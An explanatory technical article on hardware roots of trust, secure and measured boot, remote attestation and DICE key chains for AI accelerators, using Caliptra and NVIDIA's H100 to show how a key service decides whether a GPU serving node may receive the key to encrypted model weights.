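# Hardware Roots of Trust and Measured Boot for AI Accelerators, Including Caliptra

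## What a serving node must prove about its firmware

A hardware root of trust is a small part of a chip, made up of circuitry and code that nobody can change. Every later security check on the chip assumes that this part works correctly. In measured boot, each stage of start-up, beginning with the root of trust, records a fingerprint of the next stage's code before running it. The chip can then sign the list of fingerprints and send it to a remote party, who checks it before trusting the machine with anything valuable. This exchange is called attestation.

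AI accelerators acquired these features piecemeal. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces NVIDIA's version through four generations. The V100 authenticated its own firmware, the T4 encrypted it, the Ampere generation added a separate microcontroller to check it, and the H100 added a mode meant to keep a customer's data from the server's operator. NVIDIA's design is largely closed, whereas the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes an open-source root of trust intended for every kind of data-centre chip, including GPUs.

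### A server asks for a key

Suppose a company keeps a language model's weights encrypted on disk and rents a server with eight GPUs in another firm's data centre to answer users' requests. Such a server is called a serving node. When it starts up, it asks the company's key service for the key that decrypts the weights. If the service releases the key, the node loads the weights into its GPUs and begins serving users. The service cannot recall a key after releasing it, so it must first determine, over a network, whether the node is running the correct firmware.

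Machines like this are ordinary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports serving models of up to 397 billion parameters on an Intel host with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, each with 183 GB of usable memory. The request for a key is also realistic. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the IETF's reference description of attestation, gives nearly the same example, in which a manufacturer's service releases a model, or the key to a model already on the device, only after the device passes attestation. The possible attackers in that example include the customer who bought the device.

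By default, the operator of such a server can read everything. Asad and Grunseid list the prompts, generated tokens and weights as plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips. A confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host's operator and software, prevents this access when the GPU runs in a matching mode. The GPU still has to compute on plaintext, though. Asad and Grunseid describe the data as encrypted in GPU memory too, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs how the H100's version of this mode works, describes plaintext in GPU memory behind a firewall that keeps the host out. This second account is more detailed, and it places the GPU's firmware on the same side of the firewall as the plaintext.

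### What firmware an accelerator runs, and where it sits

Firmware is software that gives low-level control over a device's hardware and is usually stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) from NIST, the US standards institute. It runs below the operating system and its drivers. Besides its thousands of arithmetic units, a GPU has several small control processors, each with its own firmware.

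Gu and colleagues identify three processors that matter for security on the H100. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signatures on firmware for the next processor. The GPU System Processor (GSP) handles initialisation and allocates the chip's resources. SEC2 decrypts incoming data, wipes memory between users and appears to produce the attestation report. Some of this is inference from driver code and patents, because NVIDIA documents little of it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts running as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host's CPU, and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads.

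A GPU's firmware is stored in more than one place. The VBIOS, a series of images that the GPU needs early in start-up, is in a ROM on the GPU, and both the GPU's start-up code and the host's driver read it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* explains. Despite the name "ROM", a person with enough access can rewrite it. NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, which copies it at start-up into unprotected system memory, from which the GPU fetches and checks it. So part of the GPU's firmware is stored on the host, which the key service has reason not to trust.

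The GPUs are also only part of the server. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* covers one eight-GPU machine and lists more than a dozen kinds of component with their own firmware versions. These include the BIOS, the power supplies, the PCIe switches and signal repeaters between CPU and GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs, and several external roots of trust that monitor other parts. Not all of this code can reach the weights, so somebody has to work out which parts can.

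### Who can replace it

The host administrator controls the server's operating system and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker with this control can flash the VBIOS, update other GPU firmware, detach and reattach GPUs, and move them between virtual machines. These are normal administrator powers, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

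A cloud operator can change a node's firmware over the network and also has physical access to the hardware. Most servers carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small second computer with its own network connection. Nertney writes that technicians who log in to it obtain full access to the node, including BIOS and GPU firmware updates, and calls the consequences of that access in the wrong hands potentially catastrophic. Such updates are routine, and NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* gives sample commands for doing them over the network, followed by a power cycle to activate the new code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the most common physical attack on a chip that accepts only signed firmware, in which the attacker swaps the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. The Caliptra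 specification's threat model covers such voltage attacks but not attacks that open the chip's package, while NVIDIA's excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks in general.

The threats also include the supply chain, meaning anyone who handles the chip, the board or the firmware before the operator does. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that malicious circuits implanted in a GPU could corrupt models or extract information. The Caliptra threat model includes a factory that plants false per-chip secrets. Attackers can compromise firmware with less effort. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that firmware for Arm's Mali GPUs passes from Arm through vendors to developers with no verification along the way, and that some vendors post it on GitHub, where a convincing fake could take its place.

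A remote intruder begins with none of these powers and has to acquire them, and the BMC is an attractive place to start. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC product, that let an attacker bypass the login remotely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that June, and Cybersecurity News reported that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. An intruder who gets in this way has many of the cloud operator's powers, but not physical access.

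### What malicious firmware could do

The clearest demonstration comes from Lu and colleagues' work on Mali GPUs, which are found mostly in phones. Several research systems were designed to protect data on a Mali GPU from a hostile operating system by keeping the data encrypted or isolated at every step. None accounted for a small control processor inside the GPU, whose firmware the operating system supplies.

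Lu and colleagues tested that processor in stages. They first modified its firmware to write a marker value into ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The marker appeared, which showed that nothing had verified the firmware. The same write to protected memory also worked. Finally, they set their code to run whenever a task arrived. The finished attack reads the GPU's data directly from the protected region after it is decrypted for processing. The encryption was sound and the isolation held against the operating system, but the modified firmware ran below both.

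*FAARM* (2025), a proposed defence against this attack, describes how an attacker could use the same access to silently alter an AI model's results, and ranks this as worse than theft. On a serving node, firmware with access to GPU memory could copy out the weights, read every prompt, or change the answers users receive, and the software above it would have no obvious sign of this. The firmware could also be hard to remove. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* says attackers target firmware because it lets them persist and evade ordinary defences.

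Mali is an easy target, and the result does not directly apply to data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's chips check signatures on their firmware, and Lu and colleagues note that AMD does not allow modified firmware either. But an attacker could gain as much on a data-centre GPU if such a check is missing or fails.

### Five building blocks

The defences use hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same string, so matching hashes mean matching files. In this field, a measurement is a hash that a device records of code or settings before they take effect.

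A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the corresponding public key can check. The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain party. In a certificate chain, the key in each certificate verifies the signature on the one below it, and the chain leads up to a root certificate that the checker already trusts. The H100's chain has five certificates, and the root is NVIDIA's. Gu and colleagues observed that the checking software discards the root certificate it receives from the driver and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

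Two parts, the fuses and the boot ROM, are physical. A one-time-programmable fuse is a tiny element in the silicon that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset, which makes it suitable for storing keys. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100 and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy during manufacture. The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs, and even the manufacturer cannot change it after the chip is made.

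A chip maker can use these parts to build secure boot, which refuses to run code without a valid signature, and measured boot, which records what ran. Nertney, writing for NVIDIA, does not treat secure boot as sufficient for the key service. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA wrote the GPU's firmware, but the customer also needs to know which version is running, because old versions with known security holes still have valid signatures.

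### The device, the verifier and the party that relies on the verdict

Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation among three roles. The attester is the device that produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and returns a verdict. The relying party, here the key service, uses that verdict and its own policy to decide what to do. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the device, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about it. A verifier can assess trustworthiness, but releasing the key is a choice to trust the node, and a cautious company may reasonably refuse a node that passed.

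Besides the device's evidence, the verifier needs an endorser, normally the manufacturer, to vouch for the device's keys, and reference values, which are the measurements that count as good. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* assigns both roles to NVIDIA for its networking chips. NVIDIA also offers a verification service for its GPUs, though customers can run the checks locally. A customer who uses that service relies on NVIDIA for the chip, its firmware, the reference values and the verification result.

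The serving node is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, one whose trustworthiness depends on an appraisal of all its parts. The key service needs evidence about all eight GPUs and the host's confidential virtual machine. If the software splits a model across the GPUs, each holds a slice of the weights, and good reports on seven GPUs don't show that the slice on the eighth is safe.

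### Six premises behind "this node is in a known state"

The key service receives a set of bytes with valid signatures. From these it must determine whether the node is in a known state, meaning that somebody has identified beforehand, as acceptable, the firmware and settings that now control it. This is a modest claim, because known firmware can still contain undiscovered bugs. It depends on six premises, all of which must hold at the same time.

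1. The signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and only that chip can use it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key produced the report. If a copy of the key exists anywhere else, a laptop can issue flawless reports about firmware that runs nowhere.

2. The root of trust behaves as specified. It takes the first measurement, and no earlier layer exists to measure it. Birkholz and colleagues note that claims about this bottom layer typically come from an endorser, so the verifier is taking the maker's word.

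3. The node measures all code and settings that matter before they take effect. Code that runs unmeasured could tamper with whatever the chip records next. Settings count as much as code: the H100 has a developer mode that keeps encryption on but reopens performance counters, which Nertney names as a possible source of leaks. The Caliptra specification requires measurement of configuration for a similar reason, since some debug settings expose a tenant's unencrypted data.

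4. The verifier can tell good measurements from bad. A hash carries no meaning until somebody matches it to a known file, and the files keep changing. Between the 26.03.1 guide and NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, the server's BIOS went from version 1.7.8 to 1.8.0 and its BMC received new firmware as well. Every changed image has a new hash, and a version that was acceptable in spring may have a published flaw by autumn.

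5. The report is recent, and it comes from the node that will receive the key. Against old reports the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the device must include in what it signs. That settles the date. It leaves open whether the chip that signed is in the machine at the other end of the connection or in a healthy one elsewhere, to which a dishonest host has forwarded the question.

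6. The node stays in the reported state. Start-up measurements describe what the chip loaded, and the node may then serve users for weeks with the key in its possession. According to Nertney, hardware on the H100 prevents any change to loaded firmware until the next reset. On Mali, *FAARM* lists overwriting the firmware between the check and its execution among the open attacks.

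## Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each stage of a chip's start-up runs the next stage's firmware only if its signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage records a measurement of the next before running it, whether or not it also blocks bad code. Many chips do both. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026), which covers using AI agents to find bugs in root-of-trust firmware, describes a boot in which each stage checks the next stage's signature and hashes it.

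### Checking signatures from the boot ROM onward

Secure boot starts in the boot ROM because nobody can replace the code there. The ROM needs a public key to check signatures. That key must be as hard to change as the ROM, because an attacker who replaced it with their own could sign any code. MacDonald and colleagues list the ROM, fuses, and other memory that the maker can write only once as the usual places to store it.

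Storing a whole public key takes many fuses. Caliptra supports ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its public keys are 2,592 bytes long, but a SHA-384 hash of one is only 48 bytes. A chip maker can therefore store just the hash in fuses and ship the key with the firmware. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a NIST draft, describes how the device hashes the key that came with the firmware, compares the result with the stored hash, and uses the key only if they match. An attacker can supply their own key with a valid signature, but the hash of that key won't match the one in the fuses.

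Caliptra's boot ROM follows a longer version of this. Its firmware consists of two images, the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware, plus a manifest with the public keys, the signatures and a table of contents that gives the hash of each image. In outline, the CHIPS Alliance's specification has the ROM do the following:

1. Hash the manifest's list of vendor keys and compare the result with the hash in the fuses.
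2. Confirm that the key in use is on that list and that no fuse marks it as revoked.
3. Check the vendor's signature on the manifest's header, and a second signature by the chip's owner.
4. Compare the table of contents with a hash in the signed header, then each image with its hash in the table of contents.
5. Compare the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.

Changing one byte of the runtime firmware changes its hash, so step 4 fails. If the attacker updates the table of contents to match, the table no longer matches the header, and only the key holders can sign a new header. The signatures on one short header protect both images.

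Regenscheid points out that anyone who steals a signing key can sign malware that devices will accept, so a design needs a way to recover from the theft. Caliptra revokes the stolen key in the fuses and uses the next one on the list.

If start-up finishes, every stage checked this way was signed with an authorised key, provided the maker had already programmed the fuses. On a blank chip, a mismatch in step 1 does not stop the boot. The result of these checks stays inside the chip, so a server that checks no signatures would send the key service the same ordinary replies over the network.

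### Old firmware with a valid signature

The signature on a firmware release remains valid after someone finds a vulnerability in the code, so an attacker can reinstall the old release and exploit the vulnerability. This is called a rollback attack, and the security version number exists to prevent it.

Suppose a vendor ships firmware 1.4 with security version number 3, then finds a serious flaw and fixes it in release 1.5, which gets number 4. Once someone raises the counter in a chip's fuses to 4, the chip will not boot release 1.4, even though that release has a valid signature. If release 1.6 only adds a feature, it can keep number 4, and the operator can still switch between 1.5 and 1.6.

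The counter has no effect until someone raises it, and it can't be lowered afterward. The CHIPS Alliance requires each of Caliptra's counters to reach at least 64 and expects vendors to use them sparingly. Returning to an older release can also be legitimate, for example when an update turns out not to work properly, as Regenscheid mentions. Caliptra also has a fuse that disables rollback protection, for vendors who prefer to handle it on a separate chip. A verifier therefore can't assume that a given Caliptra chip enforces the counter. It has to learn how the chip is configured, which signature checks don't show.

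### Recording measurements in a register

The simplest form of measured boot would be a list of hashes in ordinary memory. It would also be useless, because malicious firmware could edit the list as soon as it ran. Chips instead use a special register that software cannot write to directly. Software can only extend it with a new measurement, and the hardware then computes

new = H(old || measurement)

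where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. These are called platform configuration registers, and Caliptra has 32 of them, each 384 bits long.

An imaginary accelerator runs three stages after the boot ROM: the first mutable code, the runtime firmware, and the firmware that schedules work on the arithmetic units. The register starts at 0000. The values below are invented and have four hexadecimal digits, while a real register has 96.

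| Stage that measures | Stage it measures | Old value | Measurement | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | First mutable code | 0000 | a1f3 | 7d14 |
| First mutable code | Runtime firmware | 7d14 | 5c20 | b386 |
| Runtime firmware | Scheduler firmware | b386 | e97b | 2fe9 |

The chip signs the final value, 2fe9, and sends it to the verifier with a log of the three measurements. The verifier can't work backwards from 2fe9 to the firmware, so it starts from 0000 and repeats the calculation with the entries in the log. If it also gets 2fe9, the log matches what went into the register, and the verifier can look up each entry in its list of reference values. The log doesn't need protection in transit, since any change to it would change the final value.

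Order affects the register's final value because each new value depends on the old one. If the chip had recorded 5c20 before a1f3, the register would have gone from 0000 to, say, 91c7 and then 0e5a, not b386. Adding the measurements together would give the same total in either order. The order is worth knowing because a program that runs before the chip locks its memory can do things it could not do afterwards.

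Suppose an attacker replaces the runtime firmware with a malicious version whose hash is 66d8. The first mutable code measures it before running it, which changes the register from 7d14 to f05b. To hide the replacement, the malicious firmware must get the register back to b386. It can't write that value directly, and resetting the chip would make the boot ROM start measuring again from the beginning. It can only extend the register, so it must find a value m for which H(f05b || m) = b386. That takes about 65,000 guesses with four digits, which a laptop could make almost immediately, but around 2^384 guesses with 384 bits, which is too many for any computer.

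The malicious firmware can still falsify the measurements of what loads after it. It now measures the scheduler firmware, so it can record the correct value, e97b, while loading something else. The verifier would see a bad entry followed by a good one, and it should disregard the good one because entries are reliable only up to and including the first bad one.

Caliptra applies this to firmware updates that take effect without a restart. It keeps one register for the current firmware and another that accumulates every version since the chip last started from cold. The CHIPS Alliance works through a device that goes from version A to a known-bad version B and then to C. The current register shows only C. The cumulative register and its log also show B, which could have tampered with other measurements kept in ordinary memory while it ran but could not remove its own entry. (Registers are not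 the only way to tie measurements to a report. DICE, which Caliptra also uses, feeds them into the derivation of the chip's keys.)

By itself, measured boot stops nothing. A chip that only measures will run any firmware at all and then report it accurately.

### Cases where the two disagree

Secure boot accepts correctly signed firmware with a newly disclosed flaw until someone releases a fix and raises the counter on each chip. With measured boot, the company running the key service can remove that firmware's hash from its verifier's list of reference values, so that no node running the firmware gets a key. The company can do this without changing the chips and can reverse it later. Caliptra also includes the firmware's security version number and the one in the fuses in its certificates, so the verifier can require a minimum number without knowing every hash.

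In the opposite case, a chip measures unsigned firmware faithfully but doesn't stop it from running. The verifier doesn't recognise the firmware's hash, so the key service withholds the key and the weights stay encrypted. The firmware can still damage the device or read whatever was already on it. Unrecognised firmware may also be harmless, and an owner who compiles their own can add its hash to their list so that the verifier accepts it. In the simpler of its two modes, Caliptra checks signatures only on its own firmware. It records measurements of the chip's other firmware and leaves the checking of that firmware to the chip's designers.

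A measurement taken after a boot stage has run is weak evidence of what ran. The stage could have put a clean copy of the official firmware in its place, or changed the program that does the measuring, and the hash would still look correct. Secure boot helps if it checks the signature before the stage runs, because the stage then at least had a valid signature when it started. To avoid late measurements, the CHIPS Alliance has each stage deposit the next one's measurement before running it. Early in start-up, Caliptra's ROM can hold at most eight measurements from the surrounding chip, and a chip that exceeds this limit must turn attestation off until the next cold reset. The rule is harsh, but a missing report is safer than one with an invisible gap. Caliptra records the measurements that the surrounding chip sends it, so correct timing alone doesn't protect against false ones. Its threat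 model lists false measurements from that chip as an attack but doesn't name a countermeasure.

A chip can also start correct code with debug access switched on. The signature is valid and the code's hash is correct, but someone at the debug port may be able to read the chip's memory. Only a measurement of the settings reveals the difference. Before Caliptra's ROM records the hash of the first mutable code, it extends the register with a block of settings that includes whether debug access is locked and whether rollback protection is off, so a different setting changes every later value of the register. Regenscheid notes that verifying settings is difficult because users are often supposed to change them. Measurement suits settings better than signatures do because a vendor can't sign every combination in advance, while a chip can record the one in use and let the verifier judge it.

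Neither mechanism protects well against a vendor that signs a harmful update, whether under pressure or because of a corrupt employee. Secure boot accepts the signature. If the update also raises the security version number and someone advances the counter, the chip will then refuse to go back to the harmless version. Measured boot records the new hash correctly, but the reference values usually come from the same vendor, which will have listed the hash as good. Measured boot is more useful against a thief with a stolen signing key, because the thief's firmware passes the signature check but its hash is not on the vendor's list. To guard against the vendor itself, a customer can refuse new reference values until someone independent has examined the code. Caliptra's second signature similarly lets the chip's owner withhold approval, if the owner and the vendor's key holders are different people.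 Both precautions depend on someone finding the problem. If nobody finds it in time, old attestation reports can still show which nodes ran the update, provided that the company kept them.

### Protection, detection and recovery

The usual framework for these duties is NIST's SP 800-193, the final version of which was published in May 2018 after Regenscheid's draft. It covers the whole platform, meaning the hardware and firmware a computer needs to start and operate, and the draft lists graphics processors among the parts that need protection. Recent projects still use it, and OpenPRoT's specification for server firmware presents the same three duties.

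Protection means keeping bad firmware out of storage. Regenscheid says devices should check the signature on an update before the update finishes, prevent any other change to the storage, and be able to block unauthorised returns to older versions with known weaknesses. Detection means discovering corrupt firmware or settings before the device uses them. Recovery means restoring a good copy, from a protected backup or over the network, even after a successful attack on the main copy.

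Secure boot's rollback protection falls under protection, but its signature check at start-up counts as detection because the bad firmware has already reached the device by then. Measurement serves only detection. A local check can stop the boot and call for a repair immediately, whereas a remote verifier can detect the problem only when the report arrives, after the firmware has started. The verifier's main remedy is to advise the key service against releasing the key.

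Each duty also needs its own root of trust, or a chain of components that starts from one. Regenscheid defines a root of trust partly as a component whose misbehaviour nobody can detect. This is why a flaw in the boot ROM is so serious, since it can undermine both the signature checks and the measurements.

The core of Caliptra does only part of this work. It detects corruption in its own firmware and supplies measurements that the rest of the chip can use to detect corruption. An optional larger version of Caliptra or a separate chip on the board handles updates and recovery. The CHIPS Alliance argues that this division does not reduce security, because an attacker with physical access can easily defeat updates and recovery wherever they are handled. NIST's position on recovery seems to have softened. The draft required a device's detection mechanism to be able to start a recovery, but the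 final text, as the CHIPS Alliance quotes it, only recommends this.

Recovery affects the key service less than the operator, since a node that won't start can't leak weights. But a careless recovery can restore the firmware version that the attacker exploited, and Regenscheid warns of a cycle in which the device is repeatedly attacked and repaired. A fresh attestation report would show which version the recovery restored.

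### Mali GPUs and the FAARM proposal

Lu and colleagues' attack on Arm's Mali GPUs worked because nothing checked or recorded the firmware that the operating system supplied. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) reports that billions of Android devices have Mali GPUs. Google and Arm have worked together to fix bugs in the GPU's software and firmware and to restrict which parts of its driver an attacker can reach. This should make it harder to take over the operating system through the driver, but Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the operating system.

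Lu and colleagues explain why adding a signature check would be awkward for the research systems they attacked, which keep the amount of trusted code small so that people can examine it. Those systems contain about 5,000 lines of trusted code, whereas the code that handles the GPU's firmware has about 60,000. Trusting all of that code as well would make the trusted part about thirteen times as large.

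*FAARM*, from October 2025, proposes moving only the firmware check into the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The driver stays untrusted and hands the firmware to the monitor, which hashes it, verifies the vendor's signature and compares the version with a stored counter. The monitor then copies the firmware into the control processor's memory and locks that memory. Because the monitor does this in one uninterrupted sequence, the operating system cannot swap the firmware between the check and its use. The design depends on the monitor having no flaws and on the hardware letting it load and lock the firmware safely. Without a hardware lock, the monitor has to check the firmware again at the start of each secure session, which gives weaker protection.

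In *FAARM*, hashing and signature verification took an average of 1.34 milliseconds over 100 runs and locking took 0.22, for a total of 1.56. The paper puts this overhead below 2% of a typical GPU start-up, which takes more than 100 milliseconds. All 50 attacks with altered firmware and all 50 with an old version failed.

The prototype was emulated in Google Colab, an online programming environment, rather than run on a Mali GPU. Ordinary programs stand in for the driver and the secure monitor, and a file holds the version counter. The timings therefore show, as expected, that the cryptography takes little time on a cloud computer, but not how long a real secure monitor would take or whether the lock would hold on a real chip.

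As written, the version rule in *FAARM* would also make the monitor reject unchanged firmware at the next start-up. The monitor stores the version of the last firmware it accepted and accepts only a higher one, so the same firmware would fail the check. Caliptra avoids this by rejecting only firmware whose version number is lower than the counter.

*FAARM* is a form of secure boot, although its full name includes the word "attestation". It produces no signed report for a remote party and leaves remote attestation to future work. Prioritizing secure boot is right for a phone, because the data is already on the device and a record of malicious firmware would come too late to protect it. Attestation is more useful for a serving node, because the node receives its key only after attestation.

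## How a chip gets an identity tied to its firmware

A chip signs its attestation report with a private key. The simplest design would give each chip one permanent key, but some firmware would then need permission to use it, and an attacker who took over that firmware could use the key to sign false measurements. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard from the Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by giving each version of the firmware a different key. Modified firmware still gets a key, but that key's certificate contains the modified firmware's hash.

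### Deriving each secret from the last

A DICE chip starts with a unique device secret (UDS), a large random number that no other chip should have. At start-up, the root of trust measures the first code it is about to run and combines the measurement with the UDS. The result is a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI). The root of trust gives the CDI to that code and blocks access to the UDS until the next reset. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) suggests this calculation:

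CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first code))

H is a hash function. HMAC is a keyed hash that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Nobody can compute that value without the key or recover the key from the value, so code that has the CDI cannot discover the UDS. The standard also allows a plain hash of the two inputs joined, but HMAC gives about twice as many bits of security with the same hash function.

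Later stages repeat the calculation, and each CDI takes the place of the UDS for the next one, as the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* explains. In general:

next CDI = HMAC(current CDI, hash of next code and security state)

The security state consists of settings such as whether debug access is open. The standard doesn't specify exactly what goes into the message. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies such details for products that adopt it, and Caliptra defines its own.

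A stage gets its signing key by feeding its CDI into a key generator that adds no randomness, so the same CDI always produces the same key pair. The chip can therefore recreate its private keys at each cold boot and doesn't have to store them. Caliptra's hardware generates an elliptic-curve key pair in about 2.3 milliseconds at 400 MHz, according to the CHIPS Alliance.

DICE does not measure itself. The standard lets a manufacturer build a DICE engine that it can update later, and specifies that an update should normally leave the CDI unchanged, so a verifier would see no sign of it. Caliptra avoids this by performing the first derivations in its boot ROM.

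### Caliptra's chain of keys

Caliptra repeats the derivation at several levels, and the key at each level signs a certificate for the key below it. (It makes two key pairs per level, one of them for post-quantum signatures, but following one is enough here.) In the CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, a cold start goes as follows:

1. The hardware decrypts the UDS and a second secret called field entropy, which the chip's owner can program.
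2. The ROM computes a CDI from the UDS and a fixed label, then erases the UDS. From this CDI it generates the manufacturer identity key, or IDevID. The manufacturer issued a certificate for this key in the factory.
3. The ROM mixes the field entropy into the CDI and generates the owner identity key, or LDevID. It signs a certificate for the LDevID with the IDevID private key, then erases that private key.
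4. The ROM mixes in a register value that covers the security state and the hash of the first mutable code (FMC). From the result it generates the FMC alias key, signs its certificate with the LDevID private key, and erases the LDevID private key. Only now does the FMC start running.
5. The FMC mixes in the hash of the runtime firmware and generates the runtime alias key. It signs that key's certificate with its own alias key, then passes the new key and CDI to the runtime firmware while withholding its own.

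The IDevID and LDevID identify the chip, because they are derived without any firmware measurement. An alias key identifies the chip together with the firmware it started.

After checking the chain of signatures, the verifier reads the FMC's hash and the security state from the FMC alias certificate, and the runtime firmware's hash from the runtime alias certificate. Certificates are public, so anyone could copy the chain and present it as their own. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), the verifier therefore sends a nonce, which the device signs with the private key for the last certificate in the chain.

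Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware without a restart, but not its FMC, because a new FMC would need a certificate from a key the chip has already erased. The CHIPS Alliance accepts this restriction because it regards keeping the IDevID and LDevID private keys after start-up as a vulnerability.

### Keeping the device secret from software

The fuses hold the UDS as 512 encrypted bits, and only Caliptra's hardware has the key to decrypt them. The hardware decrypts them only at a cold boot, when the chip starts from power-off. The decrypted value goes into the key vault, a block of storage that software can use but not read. For example, the ROM can make the HMAC circuit take its key from slot 0 and put the result in slot 6 without reading either value.

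As soon as the UDS and field entropy are in the vault, the ROM triggers the hardware to clear the decryption key and the registers that held the encrypted values. The ROM clears the UDS after computing the first CDI. On a warm reset, which restarts the chip without cutting the power, Caliptra keeps its existing keys and does not decrypt the UDS again. The specification forbids any replaceable code in the surrounding chip from reading these fuses.

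The encryption is weaker against someone who can take chips apart. The CHIPS Alliance prefers a decryption key that is unique to each chip, derived from tiny physical variations in the silicon, but it also permits one key shared by all chips of a model. It advises treating any secret built into the circuit design as having low value, because an attacker can destroy one chip to extract it and nobody will notice the loss.

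### What one changed byte does

Suppose a vendor changes one byte of Caliptra's runtime firmware and signs the new release without changing the security version number. The table shows the chip's public keys before and after the update, and what would happen if the changed byte were in the FMC instead. The values are invented and shortened to four digits.

| Key | Original firmware | One byte of runtime firmware changed | One byte of FMC changed |
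|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | 8c20 | 8c20 | 8c20 |
| LDevID | 41fe | 41fe | 41fe |
| FMC alias | d70b | d70b | 1a95 |
| Runtime alias | 6e33 | b948 | 0f7c |

Changing the runtime firmware affects only the last certificate in the table's chain, which gets a new key and a new hash. Changing the FMC affects the last two certificates. In that case, the runtime alias certificate still lists the same runtime hash, but the key it certifies and the key that signed it are both new. If the vendor had also raised the security version number, the FMC alias key would have changed even with an identical FMC, because that number is part of the security state.

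If an attacker changed the byte in the FMC and got past the signature check, the ROM would still measure the altered code and issue a certificate for key 1a95 containing the altered hash. To pass as the original, the attacker's code would need the private key that matches d70b. That key comes from a CDI that the chip did not compute during this boot, and the ROM has already overwritten the secret needed to compute that CDI. As with a measurement log, the verifier should ignore everything after the first bad entry, which here is the FMC alias certificate.

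DICE gives less protection if the correct firmware has a bug that leaks its CDI. Whoever obtains the CDI can generate the same alias key and sign reports elsewhere. The Trusted Computing Group recommends making a leaked CDI obsolete, for instance by fixing the bug, which changes the firmware's hash and therefore its CDI. But the old certificate's signature is still valid, so the verifier must also stop accepting the old firmware's hash.

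A firmware update changes the runtime CDI, so a chip could no longer read data it had encrypted with a key derived from that CDI. Caliptra's ROM therefore derives a separate series of keys from the LDevID's CDI, one for each security version number. Applying a one-way function to the key for number 5 gives the key for number 4, and so on. Firmware with number 5 can therefore read data stored by firmware with number 4, but the older firmware can't read data stored by the newer firmware.

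### Why the owner's key and the debug state count

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner. But if the owner has not stored a hash of its public key in the fuses, the ROM accepts whichever owner key arrives with the firmware. Someone else could then sign as the owner and install a vendor release that the real owner had rejected.

Caliptra uses the hash of the owner's key when deriving the FMC alias key, and lists the hash in the alias key's certificate. If a different owner approves the same firmware, the alias keys are different, and a verifier that has the hash of the right owner's key can reject that firmware.

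The debug state is also an input to the key derivation, because someone using an open debug port could alter a program after the ROM has measured it. A chip with an open debug port gets different alias keys, and its FMC alias certificate carries a debug flag.

As a further, stronger defence, Caliptra's hardware clears the key vault and replaces the UDS with a publicly known value when someone opens debug access. Keys derived from that value can't be used to impersonate the chip, because the manufacturer never certified the corresponding IDevID. The DICE standard similarly requires that any attempt to read the UDS while debug access is open must fail or return an unrelated value. The security firm NCC Group (2023), which audited Caliptra, made it a goal that certificates created under debug should not lead back to the manufacturer's.

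### Copied secrets and forged requests in the factory

All of this supports premise 1, that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and only that chip can use it. The premise depends on the factory steps in which the chip receives its UDS and the manufacturer certifies its IDevID. The CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 alone did not fully protect these steps.

The most damaging failure is a copied secret. A manufacturer may generate the secret on an outside machine and write it into the fuses, and whoever controls that machine can keep a list of the values. If all chips of the model share one key for decrypting these values, an attacker with the list can dismantle a single chip to get the key and then compute the UDS of every chip on the list. Anyone with a chip's UDS can use a laptop to derive the IDevID private key and issue a full chain of certificates for any firmware. The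 real chip still works normally, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

In the larger version of Caliptra 2, the chip can generate the secret itself and write it directly to the fuses, so no outside machine is involved. The CHIPS Alliance still assumes that an attacker in the supply chain may have the chip and practically unlimited time to disturb its power supply or study its electrical signals. It wants the fuses to be impossible to read without destroying the chip, so that an attacker cannot learn the secret and then pass the same chip on to a customer.

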